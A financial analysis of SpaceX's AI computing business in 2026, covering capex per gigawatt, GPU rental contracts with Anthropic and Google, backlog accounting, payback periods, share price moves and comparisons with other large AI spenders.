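If equipment takes an average of one quarter to go from SpaceX's capex figures into operation, the 0.7 GW added between April and September 2026 would have come from the $23.6 billion of AI capex in the first half of the year. That works out to $34 billion per gigawatt instead of $46 billion. Over the whole 15 months, the same shift lowers the cost per gigawatt from $38 billion to $26 billion. The true delay is unknown, and it must be longer for a power plant than for a rack of chips.

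SpaceX's third-quarter spending suggests that it was paying for future capacity. At Hargreaves Lansdown's prices, the 0.3 GW it added would have cost $9 billion to $15 billion. It spent $16.4 billion, which leaves $1.4 billion to $7.4 billion for capacity that was not yet running. The company's fourth-quarter forecasts also support this. If it spends $35 billion to $40 billion and reaches about 3 GW, spending per gigawatt will fall to around $30 billion, even if all the money goes to AI.

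Building its own power plants could also make SpaceX's capacity more expensive than the average. The plants add to capex but reduce what SpaceX later pays for electricity, whereas many data centers buy electricity from a utility as an operating cost. SpaceX's low construction costs save $9.6 billion per gigawatt compared with the benchmark, so they can offset only that much. Most of the remaining cost depends on the price of chips and memory.

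SpaceX has spent about $76,000 per chip installed since June 2025, including each chip's share of the building, network, cooling and power. This figure is based on $38 billion per gigawatt and 2 kilowatts per chip.

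## Whose AI the computers serve

SpaceX uses its data centers for its own AI products and rents capacity to other AI developers, including direct competitors. Renting brought in roughly $5.5 billion of the AI segment's $7.56 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The contracts with Anthropic and Google account for about a third of the capacity SpaceX had at the end of September, but much of the rest is hard to attribute to a particular user.

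### Three uses for the same chips

AI developers need chips for training and inference. Training creates a model by processing huge amounts of text and other data for weeks or months, adjusting the model until it performs well. Inference means running the finished model, for example when someone asks Grok a question. SpaceX does both for its own products and also rents chips to other companies for their own training and inference.

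A chip adds the same amount to capex whether it is used to train Grok or to answer questions for Anthropic's customers, so capex figures don't show how much SpaceX spends on each use. SpaceX can also switch a chip from one use to the other later. Its prospectus, as quoted by Willison (2026), said the company could use its computers for its own AI applications while giving customers access to "select compute capacity".

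Operating costs are a better clue. Companies normally record the cost of training under research and development, and the cost of serving paying customers under "cost of revenue". Between the first and second quarters of 2026, when the first large rental contract began, the AI segment's cost of revenue rose from $456 million to $1,106 million, according to SpaceX. Its research and development expense fell from $2,379 million to $2,178 million, even though installed capacity grew by 40%. SpaceX probably gave customers most of the capacity it added, and perhaps some that it had been using for research. The exact share that customers use can't be calculated from these figures, because they also include salaries and the cost of running X.

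### The rental contracts

SpaceX signed its first large contract on 3 May 2026 with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, according to *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors, 2026). Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June 2026 while the capacity came into service. Thirty-five months at the full fee come to $43.75 billion, and the two reduced months bring the total close to the "nearly $45 billion" in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). According to later reports, the total could reach $84.5 billion.

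Accounts differ on which computers Anthropic's deal covers. Bavto says the contract gives Anthropic exclusive access to all of Colossus, with at least 220,000 GPUs. The prospectus mentions capacity at both Colossus and the newer Colossus II. Bloomberg Law calls the deal "expanded", so Anthropic may have started with Colossus and added part of Colossus II within weeks. Anthropic was short of computing capacity at the time, and it raised its customers' usage limits the day it announced the deal.

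On 5 June, Google agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029, or $30.4 billion over 33 months, for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs and the equipment around them. That is about $8,400 per GPU per month. Capacity was to build up through September at a reduced fee, so the full payments began only after the third quarter. SpaceX did not say where Google's GPUs would be. If Anthropic has all of Colossus, they must be at Colossus II or somewhere newer. Each of the first two clusters at Colossus II is also 110,000 GPUs in size. Musk had earlier suggested that he would keep Colossus II for xAI.

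Google already owns a great deal of computing capacity. According to The Next Web (2026), it described the deal as "bridge capacity" to meet demand for Gemini Enterprise, its AI product for businesses. The phrase implies a temporary arrangement, so Google may not intend to stay in the deal until 2029.

In July, SpaceX signed further contracts worth $6.7 billion over six months, starting in October. Johnsen, the finance chief, did not name the customers when he announced the contracts on the August call. KSL lists Reflection AI, a much younger American developer, as a third customer besides Anthropic and Google.

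| Contract | Signed | Fee | Period | Capacity | Cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3 May 2026 | $1.25 billion a month, less in May and June 2026 | through May 2029 | Colossus and part of Colossus II | 90 days' notice |
| Google | 5 June 2026 | $920 million a month, less before October 2026 | October 2026 to June 2029 | about 110,000 GPUs | 90 days' notice, after 31 December 2026 |
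| Customers not named | July 2026 | about $1.1 billion a month on average | six months from October 2026 | not given | not given |

The two long contracts can be cancelled well before their end dates. Either side can leave the Anthropic contract with 90 days' notice. The same rule applies to the Google contract after 31 December 2026, so it could end around the start of April 2027, six months after the full payments begin. Google could also leave, or take fewer GPUs at a lower fee, if SpaceX failed to deliver all of them by 30 September and did not catch up within a month.

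SpaceX can also cancel. If it wanted the chips for Grok, or found a customer willing to pay more, it could take them back in about three months. Customers that depend on this capacity therefore bear some risk too, particularly Anthropic, which rents these computers from a competitor.

### Why the backlog is smaller than the contracts

SpaceX's backlog, the revenue it has under contract but has not yet earned, grew from $47.5 billion at the end of June 2026 to $63 billion at the end of September. About $42 billion of the September figure was due within 12 months.

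The payments still scheduled under the contracts in the table came to more than that, about $77 billion on 1 October. Anthropic had 32 months left at $1.25 billion a month, or $40 billion. Google had yet to pay any of its $30.4 billion, and the July contracts were worth $6.7 billion. The sum would be higher with the larger total later reported for Anthropic. SpaceX's backlog also covers the whole company, so it should include work such as rocket launches and government satellite contracts.

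The likely explanation is that the contracts can be cancelled. SpaceX reports a related figure, "contracted sales", which it defines as the value of a contract for the period in which neither side can cancel. By that measure, the cloud services agreements it signed in the second quarter were worth $14.1 billion, although the Anthropic and Google contracts alone had a face value of about $75 billion.

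The published terms account for most of the $14.1 billion. The new contracts produced $1.6 billion of revenue in the second quarter, presumably most or all of it from Anthropic. Ninety days of notice add $3.75 billion, and Google's first six months at the full fee add $5.5 billion. The total is $10.9 billion, which leaves $3.2 billion for Google's reduced fees before October and for other customers. If SpaceX applies the same rule to its backlog, as accounting standards generally require for contracts that either side can leave without a large penalty, the $63 billion excludes most of the $70 billion that Anthropic and Google are still due to pay.

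By the same method, only about $16 billion of the $42 billion due within 12 months would come from the contracts in the table. The other $26 billion would have to come from launches, government work, Starlink and AI contracts signed later. Some of that $26 billion is probably new AI business. SpaceX said in its October filing that additional cloud agreements had increased the capacity it was preparing for outside customers, according to EconoTimes.

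Backlog is therefore a conservative measure of what SpaceX might receive. Anthropic and Google will pay far more than the backlog includes if they stay until 2029. If both leave at the first opportunity, SpaceX will have to find new customers for at least 330,000 GPUs or use them itself.

### Where the AI segment's revenue comes from

SpaceX divides the AI segment's revenue into two lines. In the third quarter, advertising brought in $538 million and "solutions and infrastructure" $7.022 billion, according to Expansión's *La “Superinteligencia” ya es el negocio más grande de SpaceX* (2026). The second line combines computer rental with subscriptions and software. It presumably includes Cursor's $608 million, which would leave $6.4 billion for computer rental, Grok, X subscriptions and smaller items.

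Earlier quarters help to separate rental revenue from the rest of solutions and infrastructure revenue. In the first quarter of 2026, before the large rental contracts, solutions and infrastructure brought in $475 million. In the second quarter it brought in $2,194 million, of which $1.6 billion came from the new contracts and about $0.6 billion from everything else. In the third quarter, renting would have brought in $5.8 billion if that remainder had stayed flat, or $5.2 billion if it had doubled.

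| Source | Revenue, Q3 2026 | Share of segment |
|---|---|---|
| Renting out capacity (estimate) | $5.2 billion to $5.8 billion | 69% to 77% |
| Grok, X subscriptions and other (estimate) | $0.6 billion to $1.2 billion | 8% to 16% |
| Cursor, from 14 August | $0.61 billion | 8% |
| Advertising | $0.54 billion | 7% |

Anthropic's full fee for three months is $3.75 billion, about half of the AI segment's revenue and a quarter of SpaceX's total revenue. The estimate leaves another $1.5 billion to $2.1 billion of rent. Part of this could be Google's reduced fees during the build-up, and part could come from Reflection AI or additional capacity for Anthropic.

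Renting also explains most of the segment's growth. Gulf News reports that revenue from solutions and infrastructure rose by $6.7 billion from a year earlier. (The July contracts are also worth $6.7 billion, but that is a separate figure.) The increase implies that in the third quarter of 2025 this line brought in about $0.3 billion and advertising about $0.5 billion, nearly as much as advertising brought in during the same quarter of 2026. Advertising revenue recovered from $367 million in the second quarter of 2026 to $538 million in the third.

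The rental share should rise again in the fourth quarter. At the contracted rates, Anthropic would pay $3.75 billion and Google $2.76 billion. The July contracts could add as much as $3.4 billion, depending on how quickly they build up. Together, these contracts could bring in nearly $10 billion, compared with about $5.5 billion in the third quarter. Cursor, at its recent pace, would bring in only about $1.2 billion over a full quarter.

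### How much capacity goes to Grok

On the August call, an analyst asked how SpaceX would divide its capacity in 2027 between training Grok and renting to others. Musk said he expected "maybe 10%" to go to Grok training. According to SpaceX's transcript, he added that this share would fall over time and that far more capacity would go to inference or customers.

So the 10% is a rough forecast for training alone. It leaves out the chips that run Grok for its users, so the share that serves SpaceX's own AI must be higher. Musk did not say how the other 90% would be split between Grok's users and outside customers.

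The contracts allow a partial estimate of how much power the customers' chips use, which the table below compares with the 1.7 GW that SpaceX had at the end of September. The estimate assumes that each chip uses 2 kilowatts, except at Colossus, where the chips are older, and that the July customers pay the same price per chip as Google. Johnsen said that the terms were improving with each agreement, so those customers may be getting fewer chips for their money.

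| Use | Chips | Power | Share of 1.7 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, at Colossus | over 220,000 | 0.3 to 0.4 GW | 18% to 24% |
| Google | about 110,000 | 0.2 GW | 13% |
| July contracts, from October | up to about 130,000 | up to 0.3 GW | up to 16% |
| Grok training, at Musk's 10% | about 85,000 | 0.17 GW | 10% |
| Everything else | not known | about 0.7 GW | about 40% |

The last row includes whatever Anthropic rents at Colossus II, Reflection AI's capacity, inference for Grok, the computers behind X and Cursor, and chips that are idle or still in testing. Outside customers could therefore have had from half to well over three-quarters of the September capacity once the October contracts began. The estimate is rough because SpaceX was still installing chips and may have met some of the new contracts with later deliveries.

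Research probably used more than a tenth of the capacity earlier in the year. The AI segment's research and development expense rose by $1.06 billion between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. Infrastructure accounted for most of the rise, so at least $0.5 billion of the expense in the second quarter of 2026 was presumably the cost of computers. A tenth of the segment's depreciation and amortization that quarter would be only $0.2 billion. The comparison is imperfect, since infrastructure costs also include electricity and SpaceX may charge new chips to research until customers start paying for them. Still, Musk's figure fits the future he was asked about better than the spring of 2026, when SpaceX was training Grok 5 at Colossus II.

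SpaceX could rent out most of its new computers and still train Grok on far more chips than it does now. Ten percent of the September 2026 capacity is 0.17 GW, less than one of the Colossus II clusters. Hargreaves Lansdown reports that SpaceX expects about 3 GW by the end of 2026 and another 10 GW in 2027. If it gets there, a tenth of the total would be 1.3 GW, or three-quarters of its entire September capacity.

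### A cloud provider or an AI lab

KSL describes SpaceX's AI business as closer to a cloud provider's than an AI lab's. Hargreaves Lansdown goes further and says the whole company is becoming an AI infrastructure business "with a space business attached". This kind of company is also called a "neocloud", meaning a newer cloud provider that mainly rents out GPUs. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* uses the term.

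The description fits the revenue. In the second quarter, the new contracts supplied $1.6 billion of the $2.56 billion in AI revenue, or 62%, and nearly all the growth. That article therefore overstates the rental share when it attributes almost all of that quarter's AI revenue to renting GPUs. By the third quarter, the share was around three-quarters.

A company that only rented out computers would have little reason to spend as much on research as SpaceX does. Its AI segment spent nearly three times its revenue on research and development in the first quarter of 2026, and 85% of its revenue in the second. Research and development expense for the whole company rose from $3.5 billion in the second quarter to $4.6 billion in the third. If Space and Connectivity spent as much as in the second quarter, AI accounted for $3.2 billion of the third-quarter total. Some of the increase may come from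 the $1.2 billion of share-based pay in the Cursor purchase. If SpaceX charged all of that pay to research, the remaining $2.0 billion for AI would be slightly less than in the second quarter, while capacity grew by about a fifth.

SpaceX released Grok 4.5 in July, based on a model with 1.5 trillion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The company's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said customers' use of the company's models tripled at first. In October, Musk called Grok Bot, an AI agent that runs continuously, the fastest-growing product he had ever seen, according to Ekonomist's *SpaceX 2026’nın 3. çeyreğinde rekor kırdı* (2026). Neither statement includes a sales figure. By the estimate above, Grok, X subscriptions and everything else in that group earned at most $1.2 billion in the quarter. KSL notes that rivals' models have so far overshadowed Grok.

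Cursor is the stronger evidence that SpaceX can sell AI software. In its first 48 days under SpaceX, it brought in about as much revenue as Grok and X subscriptions may have in the full quarter. But SpaceX bought Cursor's customers along with the company, and before the purchase Cursor offered them models from Anthropic and OpenAI as well as its own. Its revenue therefore reflects demand for a coding tool more than for Grok. SpaceX could still persuade those customers to switch to Grok, and the two companies had already worked together on training Grok 4.5.

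SpaceX argues that its two roles support each other. In its prospectus, SpaceX (2026) said that owning its computers lets it train models faster and at lower cost. That is plausible, since it would otherwise have to rent them at today's prices. But SpaceX cannot rent out the chips it uses to train Grok. At Google's price, renting out 85,000 chips, a tenth of its September capacity, would bring in about $700 million a month, or $2.1 billion a quarter. That is more than Grok, X subscriptions and Cursor together earned in the third quarter, even on the highest estimate.

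## Whether the spending pays for itself

SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, says new computing capacity pays for itself in less than a year. That is plausible at the price Google pays, but with little margin. Google's rent would repay the average cost of a SpaceX chip, including its share of the building, network and power equipment, in a little under 12 months. A delay of a few weeks would push repayment past a year, and Google can leave after about six months of full payments.

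Johnsen made the claim twice on the August earnings call, about new AI equipment rather than everything SpaceX owns. Bavto points out that Johnsen never said which costs he was counting. The figure could cover power, cooling, land and financing, or only the chips.

### Payback, profit and return

The payback period is the time an investment takes to return its cost in cash. With steady income, it equals the cost divided by the yearly rent left after running costs. The invented chip in the first section cost $40,000, earned $20,000 a year in rent and had running costs of $4,000 a year. It would pay for itself in two and a half years ($40,000 divided by $16,000).

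Accounting profit appears much sooner. Because of depreciation, the same chip shows a profit of $8,000 in its first year. If the chip broke down after two years, the company would already have reported $16,000 of profit. It would then have to write off the remaining $24,000 of the price, for an overall loss of $8,000.

Payback also differs from the return over an asset's life because it ignores everything after the investment has recovered its cost. Over five years the invented chip brings in twice its price, a return of about 29% a year. A chip that pays for itself in 11 months and becomes worthless in the twelfth earns almost no profit. A power plant that needs six years to pay for itself and then runs for another 20 may be an excellent investment. A short payback is attractive mainly because it leaves less time for something to go wrong.

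Johnsen went further on the same call, saying AI capital was starting to look like "COGS", according to SpaceX's transcript. COGS is cost of goods sold, which companies charge against revenue immediately instead of spreading it over several years. He contrasted AI capital with launch sites, which SpaceX expects to use for decades. If SpaceX charged AI capex as COGS, the AI segment's third-quarter adjusted EBITDA of $5 billion would become a loss of more than $11 billion. That shows how far spending was running ahead of income, but it doesn't refute Johnsen, because much of the equipment had yet to earn anything.

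### A test with Google's contract

Google's rent of roughly $8,400 per GPU a month comes to about $100,000 a year. Judging whether this covers the spending also requires an estimate of what a GPU costs to install.

Hargreaves Lansdown's estimate of $30 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt works out to $60,000 to $100,000 per GPU, at 2 kilowatts each. Subtracting the industry benchmark for construction leaves $35,000 to $75,000 for the GPU itself and its share of the servers and networking. SpaceX has spent an average of about $76,000 per chip since June 2025, with everything included.

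The energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimates that a one-gigawatt data center in orbit would cost about $170 billion, roughly three times as much as on Earth, according to *SpaceX-Aktie* (Schneider, 2026). That implies a higher estimate of about $57 billion on the ground, or $113,000 per GPU.

The AI segment's results give a rough idea of running costs. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, its revenue rose by $5.0 billion and its adjusted EBITDA by about $3.9 billion, so about 22 cents of each additional dollar went to running the business. At that rate, running costs would take $22,000 of Google's yearly rent per GPU and leave $78,000. The actual cost of renting out a GPU may well be lower, because the 22 cents include Cursor's costs. Electricity is probably a small part of the cost. A GPU that draws 2 kilowatts, plus a fifth more for cooling, uses about 21,000 kilowatt-hours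 a year, which would cost $2,100 at an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

| Costs included | Cost per GPU | Payback from rent alone | Payback after running costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU, servers and networking only | $35,000 to $75,000 | 4 to 9 months | 5 to 12 months |
| Everything, Hargreaves Lansdown's low estimate | $60,000 | 7 months | 9 months |
| Everything, SpaceX's average since June 2025 | $76,000 | 9 months | just under 12 months |
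| Everything, Hargreaves Lansdown's high estimate | $100,000 | 12 months | 15 months |
| Everything, implied by Wood Mackenzie | $113,000 | 14 months | 17 months |

Johnsen's claim holds comfortably if he counted only equipment or ignored running costs. With all costs included, it holds only if SpaceX builds for less than about $78,000 per GPU, or $39 billion per gigawatt. That is possible, since SpaceX builds cheaply and its average includes some spending on capacity not yet running.

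In an analysis published by Morningstar, PitchBook used the deleted construction figure to calculate that Anthropic's original rent would cover the cost in under a month. That calculation almost certainly left out the cost of the chips.

The table assumes that every GPU starts earning the moment SpaceX pays for it and never stands idle. If the first rent arrives three months after payment, SpaceX's 12 months become 15. If SpaceX instead rents out only 80% of its new GPUs, the result is also about 15 months. In November, Musk warned that a delay of a few months between paying for computers and getting them to work reliably could cost the industry hundreds of billions of dollars in extra financing, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Says 2027 AI Cash Crunch Will Be ‘Nuts’*. Iren, a smaller company that rents out computers, moved its target for more than $4 billion of yearly contract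 revenue from the end of 2026 to January or February 2027 because of a customer's design change and late suppliers, according to the same article.

Google's contract may also be a poor guide to the next generation of chips, Nvidia's Vera Rubin. Asked on the August call whether high prices would last, Musk guessed that these chips would bring in $30 to $50 per watt. Bavto notes that he gave no time period. If he meant per year, Google already pays about $50 per watt, the top of that range. Hargreaves Lansdown estimates that the cost is also $30 to $50 per watt. If Musk's figure is annual, a year's rent would cover the cost at the middle of both ranges, before running costs.

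SpaceX's results allow an estimate of the payback period that does not depend on the price of a GPU. The AI segment's adjusted EBITDA rose by an annualized $15.6 billion between the second and third quarters, almost exactly what the segment spent on capex in the second quarter. That would imply a payback of one year, which is too optimistic because some of the increase came from Cursor and from Anthropic starting to pay its full fee for chips that SpaceX had bought much earlier.

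Payback is much slower for the AI business as a whole, which spent $58.8 billion on capex between the start of 2023 and September 2026. At the third quarter's annualized adjusted EBITDA of $20 billion, recovering that would take almost three years. This is consistent with Johnsen's claim, which covers only new equipment, but it better measures how the whole investment has done so far.

### Why a fast payback produced a small profit

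The AI segment earned $431 million in operating income in the third quarter, after $1.2 billion in share-based pay tied to the Cursor purchase. Without that pay, operating income would have been about $1.6 billion, or 22% of the segment's revenue.

Adjusted EBITDA was about $5 billion, which was $4.6 billion higher than operating income. Without the Cursor pay, the gap was $3.4 billion. Other share-based pay and smaller items came to about $0.5 billion in the second quarter. If they stayed the same in the third, depreciation and amortization rose by about 50%, from $1.9 billion to about $2.9 billion.

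SpaceX's prospectus says it depreciates "servers and networking equipment", which presumably includes GPUs, over five to six years. It depreciates data center infrastructure over 20 to 25 years and buildings over 30. SpaceX depreciates each asset by the same amount every year, even though a GPU may lose most of its market value early on.

Whether a GPU is depreciated over five years or six hardly matters at the price Google pays. A GPU that costs $76,000 adds $13,000 to $15,000 a year in depreciation, while Google's rent leaves $78,000 after running costs. The segment as a whole earns far less than this suggests because it also pays for research, for training Grok and for GPUs that are not yet earning rent. Google did not begin making full payments until October.

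The segment's reported profit depends heavily on the useful life assumed for its servers. If all $40 billion of AI capex in the first nine months of 2026 had gone on servers, it would add $8 billion a year to depreciation over a five-year life and $6.7 billion over a six-year life. The difference is about $330 million a quarter, equal to three-quarters of the segment's third-quarter operating income. With a three-year life, depreciation would be another $1.3 billion a quarter higher than with a five-year life. These amounts are somewhat too high because part of the money went into buildings and power plants, which last longer.

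If GPUs lose their earning power sooner than SpaceX assumes, the company will have to write down their value. Adjusted EBITDA would not show the loss, because it leaves out depreciation and write-downs.

Musk argued on the August call that old chips may keep their value longer than people expect, because AI models are getting better at using them. He suggested even an H100, the chip in the first Colossus cluster, might one day run an AI comparable to a human engineer. There is some evidence for this view. Barchart's *The 180-Day Lease Holding Up SpaceX's $2 Trillion IPO* (2026) says that Colossus became fully operational in December 2024 and that Anthropic was paying to use it about 18 months later. But that was during a shortage, and when chips are plentiful and electricity is scarce, an operator may earn more by replacing old GPUs with new ones that do more work for the same power.

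### If customers leave or rents fall

SpaceX depends on a few customers for its rental income. *THE CAPITAL RECOVERY CLOCK* (Perera, 2026) reports that a single unnamed AI customer supplied nearly a fifth of SpaceX's total revenue in the second quarter. That customer was presumably Anthropic, which supplied about 25% in the third quarter. Asianet Newsable reports that Anthropic's bill will rise to $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity Anthropic has ordered, which Anthropic expects in December. That is $9.3 billion a quarter, more than the entire AI segment earned in the third quarter.

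These customers can leave before their rent has repaid the equipment. Barchart reports that Musk said on X that the original Anthropic deal was a 180-day lease followed by a 90-day notice period. That guarantees about nine months of rent. Six months of Google's full fee would bring in about $39,000 per GPU after running costs, half of SpaceX's average cost per GPU.

Perera makes a similar comparison for the company as a whole. The cloud contracts that SpaceX signed in the second quarter guaranteed it $14.1 billion, 89% of what it spent on AI capex in the same three months. Perera cautions that this ratio does not measure payback. The $14.1 billion is revenue before costs, and SpaceX could use the same equipment to serve later customers.

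So the outcome depends on what the next customer would pay. Suppose Google leaves after six months and SpaceX immediately finds a customer at half the price, while running costs stay at $22,000 a year. The GPU would pay for itself in about 22 months in total, far longer than Johnsen claims but well within a useful life of five years. If the new price were a quarter of Google's, the rent would barely cover running costs and SpaceX would probably never recover the rest of its investment.

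Rents are rising for now, so Hargreaves Lansdown considers short contracts an advantage for SpaceX, because it can renew them at higher prices. Almost any AI developer can use standard Nvidia GPUs, so losing one customer would not necessarily leave them idle. But SpaceX's large customers are all in the same industry. A fall in demand for AI is the most likely reason for one of them to leave, and it would also make the others less willing to take the spare capacity.

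### Whether demand will last

SpaceX answers most of these worries by saying that the world is short of computing capacity. On the August call, Musk said that demand was growing about ten times as fast as the supply of memory chips, so prices should rise. The $6.7 billion of contracts that SpaceX signed in July, which cover only six months, support his claim. So does the AI researcher François Chollet, who said in November that GPUs were scarce and getting more expensive to rent, according to Asianet Newsable.

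Craig Moffett, an analyst at the research firm MoffettNathanson, argued in an interview published on 22 October that the AI boom will ultimately need businesses outside the technology industry to pay for AI products, EconoTimes reports. Anthropic can keep renting computers only if its customers pay enough for Claude or investors keep supplying the money. If most of those customers are technology companies hoping to sell AI products themselves, they will need paying customers too.

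SpaceX's filing does not break down AI revenue by the customer's industry, so it does not settle whether the spending pays for itself. Google's plan to use its share for Gemini Enterprise suggests that some demand already comes from ordinary companies. Across the industry, the research firm Gartner forecasts that data center owners will need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 but receive at most $3.6 trillion from AI, according to EconoTimes.

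SpaceX could still do well if Gartner is right. A company that recovers its money in one or two years needs the shortage to last only that long after it buys each batch of equipment. But each new batch needs the shortage to last another one or two years, and SpaceX's batches are getting larger. If demand fell suddenly, the company would have recovered most of what it spent two years earlier but very little of what it spent in the latest few months.

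Musk expects many smaller companies that rent out GPUs to fail. He said lenders had almost stopped financing companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centers, according to Asianet Newsable's *SPCX Rises Overnight*. Daniel Newman, head of the research firm Futurum, thinks such failures would give SpaceX more power to set prices. Newman, who owns SpaceX shares, also said that such warnings serve Musk's interests. The effect on GPU rents would depend on why the companies failed. If they could not raise money for new data centers, supply would shrink and rents would rise. If their customers had stopped paying, their existing GPUs would come onto the market cheaply.

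Even SpaceX's shareholders disagree. In Global News' *SpaceX stock sinks after first ever earnings revealed big AI spending plans*, Michael Monaghan, whose fund holds the shares, repeated Johnsen's comparison with the cost of goods. Drew Cupps of Polen Capital, another shareholder, called the relationship between capex and revenue "unsustainable" and said that either capex must fall or revenue must grow enormously. AI revenue has since nearly tripled in a single quarter, but SpaceX also announced that it would roughly double its capex in the next one.

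### The share price after the two reports

Johnsen's claim did little to reassure investors. SpaceX's shares rose 9% to $125.33 on 4 August, before the company published its results that afternoon. They fell more than 5% after the release and kept falling during the earnings call, according to Fortune (2026), and ended the next day down 14%.

Revenue was better than expected, so it cannot explain the fall. Capex was about $5 billion higher than analysts had forecast, and Global News reports that investors worried about how long Starlink's profits could support it. *SpaceX postQ* (Patra and Kapadia, 2026) found that analysts responded by raising their forecasts for both earnings and capex. The timing of share sales also mattered, because on 6 August, two days after the report, insiders and early investors could sell some of their shares for the first time, up to about 912 million by the estimates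 Perera cites.

The spending SpaceX reported in October was even higher, but investors were prepared for it. Capex of $19.59 billion almost exactly matched the $19.6 billion forecast in Freedom Bunker's *SpaceX Jumps On Blowout Quarter As AI Sends Revenue, EBITDA Soaring* (2026). AI revenue was 20% above the $6.3 billion that analysts expected, according to Financial Express' *SpaceX's AI boom pays off* (2026), and net income was more than twice the forecast. Fakti.bg reports that Will Rind, who runs the investment company GraniteShares, said investors were now watching whether SpaceX could turn its computing contracts into revenue. The third-quarter results were the first clear sign that it could. Musk also backed a merger with Tesla on the same day, which may have helped the shares too.

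Reports of the after-hours gain range from 2.5% to 8.1%, probably because they describe different moments of the evening. The gain was gone by that Friday, 23 October, when the shares closed at $147.49, slightly below their price of $147.79 just before the results. On the Wednesday between the results and that close, another 1.3 billion shares had become available for sale, more than became available in August. By 20 November the price had fallen to $127.79, about 2% above its level before the August report.

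## How the outlay compares with other AI developers

SpaceX's capex of $19.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026 was smaller than that of Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft or Meta, but it grew faster over the year and was far larger relative to revenue and cash flow. All five companies own most of the computers they use, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic mainly rent theirs, so capex is a poor measure of what those two spend on computing.

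### Owners and tenants

Rent for computing capacity normally counts as an operating cost, so an AI developer could train a leading model on rented chips and report almost no capex.

Adding an owner's capex to a tenant's rent counts the same chips twice. In its first year, the hypothetical chip from the first section would add $40,000 to its owner's capex and $20,000 to its tenant's computing costs, for a total of $60,000. After five years, the total would be $140,000. The same happens with Colossus, because SpaceX's capex includes the GPUs there and Anthropic's computing costs include the rent for them.

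The owners' combined capex, excluding rent, is therefore the measure of how much the industry is building. A single developer's computing use is the capacity it owns, plus what it rents from others, minus what it rents out. By that measure Anthropic would look much larger and SpaceX much smaller, since outside customers may have half or more of SpaceX's capacity.

The owners also rent from each other and from smaller companies. Google is one of SpaceX's largest customers. S&P Global (2026) noted in July that Alphabet expected lower profit margins because it was supplementing its own data centers with more expensive third-party capacity. Amazon's third-quarter results (2026) list Meta among the companies that recently signed cloud agreements.

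Microsoft counts some leased capacity as capex. Its capex for the quarter was about $5 billion below its forecast, which Jonathan Neilson, its vice president of investor relations, attributed to late deliveries of third-party capacity, according to CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears*. The companies that built that capacity may have included it in their capex too, so an industry total can count a little spending twice even if it excludes rent.

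### Five companies that own most of their computers

The table covers July to September 2026. Amazon's capex comes from 鲍 (2026), *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, and Alphabet's from ABC Color's *Alphabet gana 200.855 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026). Meta's comes from its own results (Meta, 2026), and SpaceX's from EconoTimes' *SpaceX Posts $4.4 Billion Profit as Capital Spending Exceeds Revenue* (2026).

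| Company | Capex | Multiple of a year earlier | Revenue | Capex as share of revenue | Capex forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $75.9 billion | 2.0 to 2.3 (estimate) | $201.9 billion | 38% | about $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | 2.1 | $127.6 billion | 40% | $195 billion to $205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | 1.3 | $92.3 billion | 49% | about $170 billion |
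| Meta | $34.9 billion | nearly 2 | $64.6 billion | 54% | $135 billion to $145 billion |
| SpaceX | $19.6 billion | 2.8 | $14.6 billion | 134% | $83 billion to $88 billion (implied) |

SpaceX's forecast for the year is the $48.1 billion it spent in the first nine months plus the $35 billion to $40 billion it expects to spend in the fourth quarter. Microsoft's accounting year starts in July, but its forecast here is for calendar 2026. In July it expected to spend $175 billion, but *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026) gives a newer figure of about $170 billion. Alphabet left its forecast unchanged in October, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026).

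The companies do not all define capex the same way. Amazon subtracts what it receives from property sales and from incentives such as government subsidies. That probably explains why Asianet Newsable's *AMZN Stock Drops 7% As AI Spending Soars Past Expectations* (2026) puts Amazon's spending on property and equipment at more than $77 billion. Meta adds its repayments on long-term finance leases, which came to just under $1 billion in the second quarter, or 3% of its capex (Tunguz, 2026).

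Leases matter more at Microsoft, which counts the full value of a finance lease as capex when the lease begins. Microsoft paid $39.4 billion in cash for property and equipment, excluding those leases, according to Freedom Bunker's *MSFT Rises On Azure Beat… But Bookings Shrink And Backlog Stalls* (2026). On that basis, its capex would be 43% of revenue instead of 49%, closer to Alphabet's share than to Meta's. These adjustments don't change the order of the five companies by dollars or bring any of the others near SpaceX's 134%.

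The figures also include spending on things other than AI. Amazon's $220 billion forecast covers warehouse robots, semiconductors and satellites, according to Boston 25 News' *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period*, though most of the money goes to its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). SpaceX's figure includes about $3.1 billion for rockets and its own satellites. SpaceX's AI capex alone was $16.4 billion, or 36% of Microsoft's total.

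Microsoft and Alphabet give a rough split of their spending between chips and buildings. About three-quarters of Microsoft's capex in the quarter went on short-lived assets, mainly processors and GPUs. A year earlier the share was half, and 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026) attributes the shift to a preference for equipment that can bring in revenue quickly. Higher memory prices also contributed, according to 陆. In July, Alphabet planned to spend about 60% on servers and the rest on data centers and networking. The cost estimates in the third section put SpaceX's equipment share at 60% to 75%, so its mix may be typical.

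### Size in dollars

The five companies spent a combined $227 billion in the quarter, and SpaceX accounted for about 9% of that. Amazon spent nearly four times as much as SpaceX, and Meta, the second-smallest spender, spent 1.8 times as much.

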